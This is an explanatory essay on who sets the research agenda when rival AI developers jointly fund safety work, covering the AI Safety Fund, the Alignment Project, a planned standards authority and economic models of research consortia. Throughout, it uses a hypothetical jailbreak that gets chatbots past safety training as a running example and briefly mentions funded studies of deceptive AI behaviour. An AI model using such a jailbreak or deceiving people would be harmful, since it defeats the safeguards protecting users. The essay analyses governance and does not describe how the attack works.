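# Who Controls the Research Agenda When Rival Firms Jointly Fund Safety Work

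## How rival firms pay for research together

Competing companies sometimes fund research together. American chipmakers did so through SEMATECH, a consortium they founded in 1987, and drug companies have done so dozens of times. Since 2023, several of the largest AI developers have paid into the AI Safety Fund, which makes grants to outside researchers. A jointly funded body is an organisation or fund that pays for research with money from two or more competing firms, with or without public or charitable money. Its research agenda is its choice of which questions to study and which to leave out.

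Suppose five AI developers pay into such a fund. A researcher proposes to test whether one trick for getting a chatbot past its safety training works on every model the five firms sell, and there is good reason to expect that it does. The result would help people who build defences, but it would embarrass all five firms. The person who decides whether the fund pays for the study may not be the one named in its charter.

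Most jointly funded bodies describe their work as precompetitive, meaning that rivals are willing to share the results because none of them expects to win customers by owning them. *Pre-Competition* (Contreras and Vertinsky, 2016), a law review article about the drug industry, collected the definitions that firms and officials use and found no agreed one. Some people mean early research, some mean any science that commercial rivals do together, and some mean data and standards that give nobody an edge. American antitrust law does not define the term either, so the label gives firms no legal protection. Firms that publicly notify the government of a joint research venture can escape triple damages under a separate statute, whatever they call the work. In practice the funders decide what the word covers. A firm that does not want a way of misusing its product tested can argue that resistance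 to misuse is a selling point, and so a matter for competition.

### Why firms pool money and why some hold back

The most obvious reason rival firms pay for research together is cost. The Institute of Medicine's *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research* summarises a 2010 workshop on cancer research where Bryn Williams-Jones of Pfizer pointed out that drug companies had all built very similar data systems. Stephen Friend of the research organisation Sage Bionetworks thought that no company could afford to own the best map of the molecular networks behind cancer for very long.

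Another reason is spillovers, the benefits of research to people who did not pay for it. *R&D Cooperation and Competition* (Katz and Ordover, 1990) cites studies in which research may have been worth more to society than to the firm that did it. Safety work probably has large spillovers. When a developer pays to learn how to detect deception in its models, much of the benefit goes to its rivals and the public, so a developer acting alone will tend to do too little. A joint fund makes some of those who benefit share the cost.

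Firms that pool money to avoid doing the same work twice should spend less on their own research, while firms that pool it to hold one another to research that none would do alone should spend more. Irwin and Klenow set out both explanations in *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, and in the published version (1996) they found that SEMATECH's members cut their research spending relative to other chipmakers. That is one consortium in one industry, but it should worry anyone who sets up a safety fund, because a firm's contribution may replace safety work it would otherwise have done in-house.

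Firms also fund joint research to gain credibility and in the hope of heading off regulation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic spent part of 2026 planning a standards body for advanced AI that would operate without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Although the body would set standards rather than fund research, the motives carry over. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary of that reporting on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that a White House plan for a public-private regulator stalled, and that officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves. The article also quotes a skeptical person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' earlier safety group, and who said that firms and policymakers sometimes create a new body to answer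 public worry about risk. A firm that joins for this reason gets much of what it wants when the body is announced, regardless of what the body later studies.

Other firms would rather let their competitors pay, which economists call free riding. Publishing research encourages this because firms that gave nothing can read the results too. Fonti, Maoret and Whitbred (2017) treat research consortia as a collective action problem for this reason. According to an IESE Insight digest of their work on a 40-member machine-tool consortium, members judged how much to commit by watching members similar to themselves. A developer in an AI fund will therefore probably look at what its nearest rival gives before considering the merits of the research. In a study described in *SEMATECH Revisited*, Horrigan measured how share prices moved after the consortium's technical announcements and found some evidence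 that non-members gained, which suggests that firms may have been tempted to free ride there too.

The threat of free riding gives the firms willing to pay leverage over the research agenda. If only three of the five developers will pay, those three can ask for a say in return, and the other two are in a weak position to object.

### Where the agenda gets set

Control of the agenda is different from control of the findings. A funder controls findings when it can edit a paper, delay it or stop its publication. The usual protections, such as a guaranteed right to publish and open data, address this, but they don't help if nobody funds a study of the chatbot trick. Outsiders can also reanalyse a slanted finding, but they have no data to work with if nobody studied the question. The distinction is not always clear. A fund that tests the trick only on models its members have already withdrawn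 has included the topic but left most of it unstudied.

*Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, a paper about building one for the ultraviolet-light industry, lists "defining the research agenda and choosing projects" first among the difficulties of consortia. Several administrative decisions also determine what gets studied. The table follows the chatbot trick through each of these decisions.

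| Decision | What someone has to settle | How the shared weakness could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Who runs the fund: a trade association, a charity, a university or a new company | The administrator depends on the same firms for its other income and does not raise the subject |
| Scope | Which questions count as shared | The founding document covers precompetitive topics only, and the firms class this one as product quality |
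| Money | Each firm's funding share (the fraction of the money it provides), and whether contributions are earmarked, meaning that the fund may spend them only on topics the funder names | All the money arrives earmarked for something else |
| Votes | Who sits on the board, and who has a veto right, the power to stop a topic or project alone | One firm blocks it |
| Project selection | Who writes the call for proposals and ranks the replies, often with a scientific advisory board of outside experts | The call does not mention the topic, so nobody applies |
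| Staff and access | Who employs the researchers, some of whom may be assignees (member firms' employees on loan for a fixed period), and which models and data they can use | The study wins a grant, but the firms do not open their models to it |
| Renewal | When the money runs out, and what a departing firm still owes | Staff avoid the topic in the year before renewal because a firm could stop paying, which is its exit threat |

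Close rivals may have particular trouble with staff and access. Majewski's *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?* (2004) examined the contracts behind American research consortia and found that direct competitors were more likely to outsource their joint research. She argues that many consortia organise themselves to keep know-how from leaking between members. Outsourcing is attractive to a safety fund because outside researchers do not answer to any one member, but they start with no inside knowledge of the products and have to ask the members for it.

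### Formal and real authority

A charter usually makes clear who has the right to decide, but it is less clear about who actually decides. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and attribute the gap to information.

Their model has a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as the board's staff. Several projects are possible, and at the start they all look alike. The board can spend effort to learn what each project is worth, and succeeds with probability E. The staff do the same and succeed with probability e. If the board is informed, it picks its own favourite, which is worth B to it. If only the staff are informed, they propose their favourite, from which the board can expect some fraction α of B. The board accepts, because a project picked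 blindly might be much worse. Its expected payoff is therefore

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of its own checking.

A board can hold the formal right to make every decision and still mostly approve what its staff choose. If the board informs itself about one decision in five and the staff know their field nine times in ten, the board's own choice prevails in 20% of cases. In another 72%, the board approves the staff's choice without having informed itself, and in the remaining 8% nothing goes ahead.

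A hypothetical safety fund has a board of one executive from each of the five firms, and its charter requires the board to approve every grant. The board meets four times a year. Three staff members read the proposals, talk to the applicants and send the board a list of twelve projects a week before each meeting. The executives skim the list and approve all twelve. If the staff left the chatbot study off because they expected trouble, the minutes show no vote on it. Aghion and Tirole point to company directors, who usually have to accept the annual report if they take no interest until it reaches them. Aghion and Tirole also find that a principal checks less when it has many agents to supervise or when a decision is urgent.

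When five funders want the same thing, each has less reason to check than a lone funder would, because it keeps only a fifth of the benefit and its effort is wasted if another funder has already done the work. Suppose the burden of checking rises with the square of the effort, and a single funder would inform itself half the time. Under the model's condition for equal partners, each of five funders would then do so only about 7% of the time, and the chance that at least one is informed would fall to about 32%, even if the staff worked no harder than before. The result can reverse if a lone funder would soon run out of time to check, since five part-time readers may then cover more than one.

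But rival AI firms do not want the same thing. Aghion and Tirole also expect that when principals disagree, one may be more likely to use a veto, or the staff may play them off against each other to get their own way.

A board too busy to read proposals can still restrict what its staff study. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who knows that one of the projects would hurt it. Even without knowing which one, the principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows that the proposal is not the harmful one. Similarly, an executive who has read none of the twelve summaries can still ask whether any of the projects tests his own company's models. Staff who expect the question will drop such a project beforehand, so rare refusals are weak evidence that a board leaves its staff alone.

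Close checking has a drawback for the funders too, because staff who expect the board to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects. A funder that wants new ideas may therefore do better to give staff the formal right to choose projects.

### When scientists should choose the questions

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, apply the same reasoning to research itself. In their model, a product is worth V if a line of research gets through all its stages. At each stage, a scientist prefers either the practical approach, which succeeds with probability p, or one that does nothing for the product. The probability of preferring the practical approach is α (a different α from the one above). A firm can order the scientist to take the practical approach, but a scientist who prefers the other one then suffers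 a loss z, so the firm must pay a wage premium of (1 − α)·z to compensate for that risk. A university leaves the choice to the scientist, so it pays no premium, but the scientist may take the approach that does nothing for the product.

At the last stage, directing the scientist raises the expected payoff by (1 − α)·p·V and the wage by (1 − α)·z, so it is worthwhile only if p·V is greater than z. The same test applies at earlier stages, with V replaced by the much smaller value of reaching the next stage. For example, suppose a drug would be worth $10 billion after ten successful stages, and success at the first stage leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing the rest. That first success is worth about $10 million, so the difference between paying a scientist $100,000 and $200,000 a year starts to matter. At the tenth stage, the difference hardly matters. Scientists should therefore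 choose the research early on, and firms should direct it later.

Leaving early research to academics can raise the chance of success considerably. In one numerical example with eight stages, the best plan leaves the first three to academics and has a 7.8% chance of success. Handing the work to a firm after one stage lowers that to 4.4%, because the firm hires too few people. Aghion and colleagues also show that a firm may ignore promising side lines of research because they are too far from a product to justify its higher wages. A firm can loosen its control, as 3M and Google did by giving some employees a day a week for their own projects. But it cannot easily promise not to interfere, and in the model managers interfere more as a payoff gets closer.

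How far this applies to safety research depends on what V stands for. In the model, V is money from a product, and everyone wants the research to succeed. A study of the chatbot trick may earn the funders nothing or cost them sales, and the model doesn't include funders who would be better off if the work never happened. That seems to strengthen the case for letting scientists choose early, exploratory questions. That case is weaker when the hazard is known and the fix is nearly ready. A fund that has to get a patch tested on five companies' systems this month needs someone who can assign the work, because scientists might well prefer a more interesting problem.

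### Two opposite pulls

If a study would expose a flaw in only one firm's model, the other four have a commercial reason to want it done and published. The firm with the flaw has a strong reason to stop the study, and may object that the research is competitive. This rivalry helps the public as long as no single firm can block a project.

If the trick works on all five models, no firm gains customers from the study. All five firms may face bad publicity, expensive repairs and calls for regulation, so they can all prefer other topics without discussing it. The research council that American cigarette makers funded together is a notorious example. Abolishing vetoes would not help, because a majority prefers to avoid the subject.

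Rival firms sometimes jointly fund research into harms from their own products. Contreras and Vertinsky describe the International Serious Adverse Events Consortium, through which drug companies looked for genetic markers of serious reactions to drugs already in use, with the aim of making the markers public. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates those companies, supported the work, which presumably made it harder to avoid. The subject was also easier to accept because doctors already knew about the reactions, and a marker showing which patients are at risk could help a company keep its drug on the market. Members of an AI fund might likewise agree to study a weakness that outsiders have already exposed, especially if the study is likely to produce a fix, but remain reluctant to look for weaknesses that nobody has reported.

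## Choosing who runs the fund: the AI safety funds since 2023

The administrator of a joint fund reads the proposals first, so the choice of administrator can decide what happens to the chatbot study before any board meets. Since 2023, AI companies have paid into funds run by three kinds of administrator. An outside nonprofit first ran the AI Safety Fund, and the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, now manages it. A British government agency runs the Alignment Project, which takes money from several of the same companies.

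### The companies' own association

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for trade associations, although it says it does not lobby. Its members' fees fund it. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. The executive director, Chris Meserole, came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and answers to a board on which each company has one seat.

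| Company | Board member | Job title |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
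| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six directors hold policy or public affairs jobs, and none has a job title that identifies them as a researcher. Such a board will probably leave technical judgements to the staff, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict for directors with little time to check them. But people who manage a company's reputation with governments are well placed to notice a project that could embarrass it.

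The conditions on the Forum's *Membership* page determine who can join that board. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. A frontier model is one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. The company must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release. It must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations, and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. These conditions should deter a company that only wants its name on the announcement. They also exclude universities, charities and governments from the board.

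An association's members are willing to tell it about their problems, which an outside administrator would struggle to get them to do. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in frontier models. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The chatbot trick is a jailbreak, so a company that discovered it could warn its rivals, and all of them could try to fix it without a public study. Users might be safer sooner that way, but outside researchers would not find out how common such weaknesses are or whether the fixes work.

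### The advisory board

The Forum's founders originally planned to give outsiders a say in its priorities. On an early page, *Our purpose*, they promised to set up an advisory board "over the coming months". They repeated the promise in October 2023 in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, where they said the board would help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities. In 2024, the Forum's *Our mission* page still described a global advisory board, with members from academia and civil society, as a future plan. The later version of the page mentions only the board of company representatives. The annual report lists no advisers either, and there is no public sign that the Forum ever appointed any.

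The Forum does consult outsiders. Its working group on AI and biology, for example, brings in outside biosafety experts to discuss evaluations and safeguards. Those experts advise on a subject the Forum has already chosen, whereas the advisory board would have helped it decide what to work on. Without the board, nobody outside the member companies has a formal role in questioning why the Forum is not working on something.

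That mattered less while the Forum only published guidance and ran workshops. Since June 2025 it has also controlled a research fund.

### An outside administrator for the AI Safety Fund

The Forum announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million from its four founding companies and philanthropic donors. The donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (the Forum now lists his organisation, Schmidt Sciences, instead) and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's annual report gives the total as $12 million.

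At first, the companies had the Meridian Institute, an American nonprofit, run the fund. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes Meridian as administering it independently. The companies had a voice through the fund's advisory committee, which included experts from AI companies, independent experts and people with grantmaking experience.

The companies had already made some important decisions before Meridian started work. In the October 2023 announcement, the Forum set the fund's main focus as new methods for evaluating models and for red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out how it fails. It linked the fund to the companies' promise at the White House that year to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. The chatbot study would have fitted this focus well. If the fund had covered only biological weapons,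 for example, even an independent administrator who liked the study could not have paid for it.

In its first round, the fund supported only research on deployed versions of models, which excluded models that companies used internally but had not released. Meridian also invited the grantees instead of holding an open competition. That was probably the quickest way to get money to known experts, but it left outsiders unable to compare the winning ideas with the losing ones. Twelve recipients shared $4 million for work on biosafety evaluations, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

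For its second round, the fund issued open calls in late 2024 for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and synthetic content. It received more than 100 proposals and awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 of them, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* and its annual report. One grant went to FAR.AI, a safety research group, for a project on the gap between safety and adversaries in language models, so the fund evidently supported at least some work on how models hold up against attackers.

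In June 2025, between those two events, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over management of the fund. This gave a trade association control of a fund that its members had presented as independent. Meridian was winding down all its operations, and nothing suggests that the companies pushed it out. The Forum also inherited the topics of the second round, because the calls for proposals had gone out months before the closure.

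It is harder to tell who chose the winners. The Forum awarded the grants in November 2025, five months after Meridian's announcement, and credited a "rigorous review process" without naming the reviewers. Either administrator could have ranked the proposals. The Forum's grant announcement did not mention the old advisory committee, and it is unclear whether the committee still exists.

The handover exposes a weakness in the original design. The fund was independent because Meridian was, and when Meridian closed, the money went to the funders' association instead of another outside body. Amazon and Meta, which are not listed among the fund's supporters, now each have a seat on the board that oversees its manager, while the philanthropic donors have none. Even if the board never looks at an individual grant, a foundation that gave money in 2023 now has less protection against company influence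 than it did then. The funders could have avoided this by naming a second independent administrator in advance.

The fund was originally meant to support and expand the whole field of AI safety research, but the Forum has also changed that. On its *AI Safety Fund* page, it now reserves the remaining money for "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security. Subtracting the two rounds from $12 million leaves at most $2.8 million before any administrative costs, enough for about six projects at the second round's average of about $470,000 per grant.

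With so little left, narrowing the scope is sensible, and any administrator might have done the same. But somebody has to decide what counts as an urgent bottleneck. One person could rank the chatbot trick first because it affects every model on the market, while another could leave it out because the companies are already working on it internally. An organisation that gets all its income from the companies now makes that decision. The first grants under the new purpose will be better evidence of how it decides than the change of administrator was.

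### A public agency for the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project pays for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation in the British government's science and technology department, launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and the total had reached £27 million by February 2026. The money comes from public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, from philanthropic funders, and from four members of the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon (through its cloud business), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

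This fund is much bigger than the AI Safety Fund, and companies seem happy to support it. OpenAI alone gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), more than 60% of what the AI Safety Fund raised from all its supporters. A company that wants credit for supporting independent research may well get more by giving to a fund it obviously does not run.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, and 60 received grants, which is about one in thirteen applications and three in five of those shortlisted. Most of the selection therefore happened at the first stage, when applicants had submitted only an expression of interest.

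The procedure appears in the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*:

1. Staff check that the applicant is eligible and passes due diligence.
2. They assess each expression of interest for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. Relevance means fit with the project's objectives, and AISI particularly welcomes proposals in its own list of priority areas.
3. Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor whom the project assigns to them.
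4. A panel that is independent of those sponsors assesses the full applications. AISI also used expert reviewers and a moderation board at this stage.
5. Each funder may then review and score applications by its own criteria, before the final decisions.

Separating the sponsors from the panel is a good safeguard, because someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will usually want it to win. Company influence could enter at the last step, where a funder with its own criteria can presumably decline to fund a project it dislikes. This is much weaker than a veto, because AISI could still pay for the project out of public funds. But such refusals could tilt the portfolio if company money made up a large part of the total.

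OpenAI's contribution is about 21% of the £27 million, enough to pay for roughly twelve of the sixty projects at the average grant of £450,000. OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money lets the project fund more proposals that reviewers have already vetted, and neither creates a new selection process nor influences the existing one.

The timing makes this believable. Applications closed in September 2025, AISI planned to decide by mid-November, and OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026. OpenAI would have struggled to influence a shortlist that AISI had drawn up months earlier. In a second round, though, staff would know from the start that OpenAI had paid for a fifth of the first and might pay again. AISI's announcement gives no separate figures for Amazon, Anthropic or Microsoft, so the companies' combined share must be higher than OpenAI's 21%,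 but outsiders can't work out by how much.

OpenAI also argued that research which needs frontier models and a lot of computing power suits the labs, while independent researchers can explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any one company's plans. There are good reasons for this division of labour, since academics probably can't compete with OpenAI on large experiments and somebody should prepare for the possibility that today's methods stop working. But it steers outsiders away from examining the companies' own products. The chatbot study would have had trouble here for a similar reason. AISI wanted mitigations for the risks of misaligned AI, so a proposal to demonstrate a weakness without fixing it might have scored badly even if no company ever saw it.

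The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that seven expert advisers guide the project's direction and research focus. Two of them have ties to AI companies. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, which is not among the project's funders. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. AISI lists only his university post, as does the government press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Advisers with company ties are a minority, and it would be difficult to find people who understand frontier models and have no such connections. But AISI and the press release should have included Kolter's board seat, especially the press release, which was about OpenAI's money.

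Another adviser's tie to a grantee may deserve as much attention. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the sixty grants. The advisers' published role is to guide direction, and the panel assessed the bids, so the tie is not evidence of favouritism. Still, administrators have to manage conflicts of interest among scientists as well as companies.

Even a publicly funded agency is not completely independent of the companies. Taxpayers cover AISI's budget, but it advertises its priority access to top models as one of its strengths and needs the developers' cooperation to keep that access. This gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them.

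### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the British government announced that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) invited future applicants to watch the project's website. AISI now states on the project's page that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grant programmes.

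AISI gave no reason in the notice. The first round turned away more than 700 applicants, including 41 from the shortlist, so lack of interest can't be the explanation. The money may have run out. The first round awarded the whole £27 million, of which £12 million had arrived after the launch, so a second round would have needed new pledges from a coalition of more than a dozen funders. AISI may also have wanted its staff for other work, or preferred smaller programmes it could run alone. There is no public evidence that a company withdrew or objected to what the project had funded.

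Whatever the reason, government control did not make the research more secure, and a scientist who spent the spring of 2026 preparing an application had nowhere to send it. Government control protected the selection of projects from the companies fairly well, but the project's survival depended on decisions that researchers could neither see nor influence.

### When a company helps announce the topics

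A company can also influence the agenda of a fund that someone else administers by helping to write the call for proposals. In June 2026, Google DeepMind announced up to $10 million for research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents from different organisations interact (*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). Its partners were Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Google is the only AI developer in the group, so this is not a case of rival firms pooling money, but a fund created by rivals could easily work the same way.

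Google DeepMind named four priority areas:

- realistic environments for testing groups of agents
- the science of how networks of agents behave and fail
- the protocols that agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments
- ways to monitor and control large populations of agents

The full call, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, cites three papers as its inspiration, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, so the company was not the only source of ideas. Schmidt Sciences runs the operations. The funders consider applications jointly, and whichever funder pays for a project may add its own restrictions to the award.

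Fit with the research agenda comes first among the selection criteria. Scientists will therefore shape their proposals around the four areas, and a company that helped choose those areas has had its influence before reviewers see any applications. The funders did include a useful check by having reviewers ask whether a market or incentive failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. This should stop a company from using charitable money for research it would have paid for anyway.

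Multi-agent safety is a good research subject because most safety evaluations test one model at a time and would miss problems that appear only when many agents interact. It is also a comfortable subject for a company to sponsor, because if thousands of agents from ten firms together cause a market crash, no single product is obviously to blame. A call for research into the failures of Google's own agents would be stronger evidence that the company was not protecting itself.

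Schmidt Sciences also supports the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. Philanthropic money counts as a check on the companies in all three, but when the same few organisations keep appearing, the check is weaker than a list of a dozen funders suggests.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would write rules instead of awarding grants, but it could affect research agendas at least as much. If a model has to pass certain tests before release, companies will pay for better versions of those tests. If the rules leave out the chatbot trick, there will be less demand for research on it.

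The idea for an American-led standards body came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who published a proposal in July 2026. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe it in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates brokerage firms, is funded by them, and is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

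Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body they tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its standards would cover pre-release tests, reports of safety incidents and the certification of outside auditors. The planners have considered several well-known people for chief executive. They have not set out what the body could do to a company that broke its rules, and little is public about its board or funding. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and no launch had been reported by the end of November.

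The government's role is still unsettled. The companies had wanted federal oversight before the White House plan stalled. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that a White House task force is now putting the accord into practice, and that under its plan the director of national intelligence may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation. That could give the Standards Authority official approval, but approval would fall well short of supervision, and it is not clear that the officials involved have the Standards Authority in mind.

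Critics doubt that AI companies can police themselves. Stan quotes Bill Gates as calling self-regulation insufficient for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it. ARI, an American advocacy group, argued in July, before the plan became public, that approved private organisations could eventually do much of the checking, but that the government must always keep the power to act when private checks fail.

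The most detailed defence of the FINRA model comes from Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. He accepts that industry capture is one of the main objections and tries to design against it. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three seats, much as FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Developers would elect their representatives together, so no company would have its own seat. A candidate for an independent seat would need majorities from both the industry and the independent members. A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the body, reducing any one developer's leverage. A government supervisor would approve the rules and write its own if the body failed to act. Thomas thinks that without this pressure, the body would have an incentive to write one adequate set of rules and stop there.

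Thomas's design gives the companies' plan only limited support, because he defends a body with mandatory membership and a supervisor, while the companies have been preparing one without government oversight. If they launched it with one seat per company and funded it with their own fees, it would be much closer to the Frontier Model Forum than to FINRA.

Thomas also gives a reason to expect even an industry-run body to enforce its rules. Each rule burdens some developers more than others, so some company will usually want its rivals held to it. But the chatbot trick works on every member's model, so a test for it would give no company an advantage over its rivals. The independent members or the supervisor would have to demand one.

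## Agreeing which questions to share

The scope clause in a fund's founding document states which subjects the money may support, and it binds whoever runs the fund. Rivals write the clause together, and each has questions it would rather keep to itself. Keeping a question private sometimes helps research, because firms often work harder on a problem when they compete over it, but sometimes it only protects the firm. Whoever drafts the clause has to work out which is true of each question.

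### When cooperation produces more research

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) sets out the standard economic model. Two firms sell the same product. Each first decides how much research to do, which lowers its production costs, and then how much to produce. Its rival gets a fraction β of the saving from that research for free. In one version, the firms choose their research separately, and in another, they choose it together to maximise their combined profit but still compete for customers afterwards.

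When little of the saving from research leaks to a rival, much of a firm's reward for research is the business it takes from that rival. Firms that plan together count the rival's loss, so they do less research. When a lot leaks, they do more, because they count the help to the rival that a firm acting alone ignores. The two effects balance when exactly half of the saving leaks.

For example, suppose the price is $100 minus the number of units the two firms sell between them, and each unit costs $50 to make before any research. A firm that wants to take x dollars off its own unit cost must spend x² dollars, so a $10 saving costs $100. The model then gives each firm's research as

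alone: x = 50(2 − β) / [9 − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

together: x = 50(1 + β) / [9 − (1 + β)²]

| Share of the saving that leaks (β) | Research per firm, deciding alone | Research per firm, deciding together | Price, deciding alone | Price, deciding together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.2 | 7.9 | $56 | $60 |
| 50% | 11.1 | 11.1 | $56 | $56 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 15.6 | $56 | $48 |

With 80% leakage, cooperation raises research by more than three quarters and customers pay about $8 less, but with 20% leakage it cuts research by about 40% and customers pay more. If the firms with 80% leakage also set their output together, they would do even more research (18.9), but the price would rise to $58, so the argument for joint research doesn't extend to joint decisions about products.

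In an erratum to the paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggested that generic research leaks to rivals more than applied development does, and that results leak more easily between standardised products. This is probably the best economic argument for limiting a fund to precompetitive work. A general method for detecting the chatbot trick would soon spread because the five products work in similar ways, but a filter that one firm has tuned to its own system might not. If the firms agreed to work on such filters only through the fund, they could do less work on them than they would have done as rivals.

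Competition between members, as well as leakage, affects how much they put into joint research. Branstetter and Sakakibara, in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), summarise a model by Michael Katz (1986) in which a consortium can be good for society even if its members spend less on research, because each of them can use what the others learn. But the joint research lowers every member's costs, and if the members compete fiercely, they end up passing the savings on to customers. Firms that foresee this put less into the joint work.

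In practice, firms do joint and private research at the same time. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two firms that do both. Joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of their total, and its share is larger when more knowledge leaks between them. A fund's scope clause sets the boundary between joint and private research, so rivals with more to protect will probably want a narrower clause.

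Like the model by Aghion and colleagues, all of these models assume that firms gain when research succeeds, which may not be true of the chatbot study. They are a reasonable guide to how rivals will share the work of fixing the flaw, but they are little help in predicting whether rivals will agree to look for it.

### Evidence from Japanese consortia

Branstetter and Sakakibara tested the predictions on research consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992, about 145 of which had usable data. The Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's technical goals to classes of patents. The economists then counted the members' patents in those classes before, during and after the joint work, and compared them with the patents of similar firms that had not joined. They needed this comparison because consortia attract strong firms and may form in fields that are already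 growing, so members might have made the same progress anyway. In the strictest version of the comparison, members gained only about 5% in patents.

They then asked why some consortia did better than others. They measured how much members could learn from each other by comparing the firms' patent portfolios, and measured rivalry by counting how often members met in 591 product markets. They also compared the same firm's results in different consortia, so that a consortium would not look good merely because it had good members.

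- Consortia whose members worked on similar technology did better, and this held up under every test they reported.
- Consortia of close product rivals generally did worse, but the effect was weaker. It was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for the unmeasured features of each consortium, and in a smaller sample with survey data it changed sign, although it was again indistinguishable from zero.
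- Consortia that did more basic research, as judged by the firms' own research managers, did clearly better.
- Bigger budgets made little difference, although poor data on spending may explain that.

The leading AI developers are close both in technology and in the market, so the findings have opposite implications for them. There is also little evidence on close rivals, because Japanese officials often chose firms that did not compete directly. On average, a member competed with any given other member in only about 17% of its markets. Patents are a poor measure of safety research too, since a firm has little reason to patent the discovery that its product fails.

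A fund may learn more from how the members behaved. Before 1990, many of the patents from joint work went to the consortium instead of the firm. Members' lead in patenting shrank around the time most consortia were ending, then grew again. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms held back useful discoveries until they could own them, although the firms may just have needed time to build on what they had learned. Firms also told them that they often ran a parallel programme in-house when a joint topic looked commercially promising. A topic can therefore be in a fund's scope while the best work on it happens inside member firms.

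Members can get around this by choosing subjects on which they do not compete. SEMATECH did so when it concentrated on the equipment and materials that chipmakers buy from suppliers, as Flamm (2009) describes in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*. AI developers could similarly study the security of the computing hardware they all buy, which would be useful but would not cover their own models.

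### The carmakers' pollution programme

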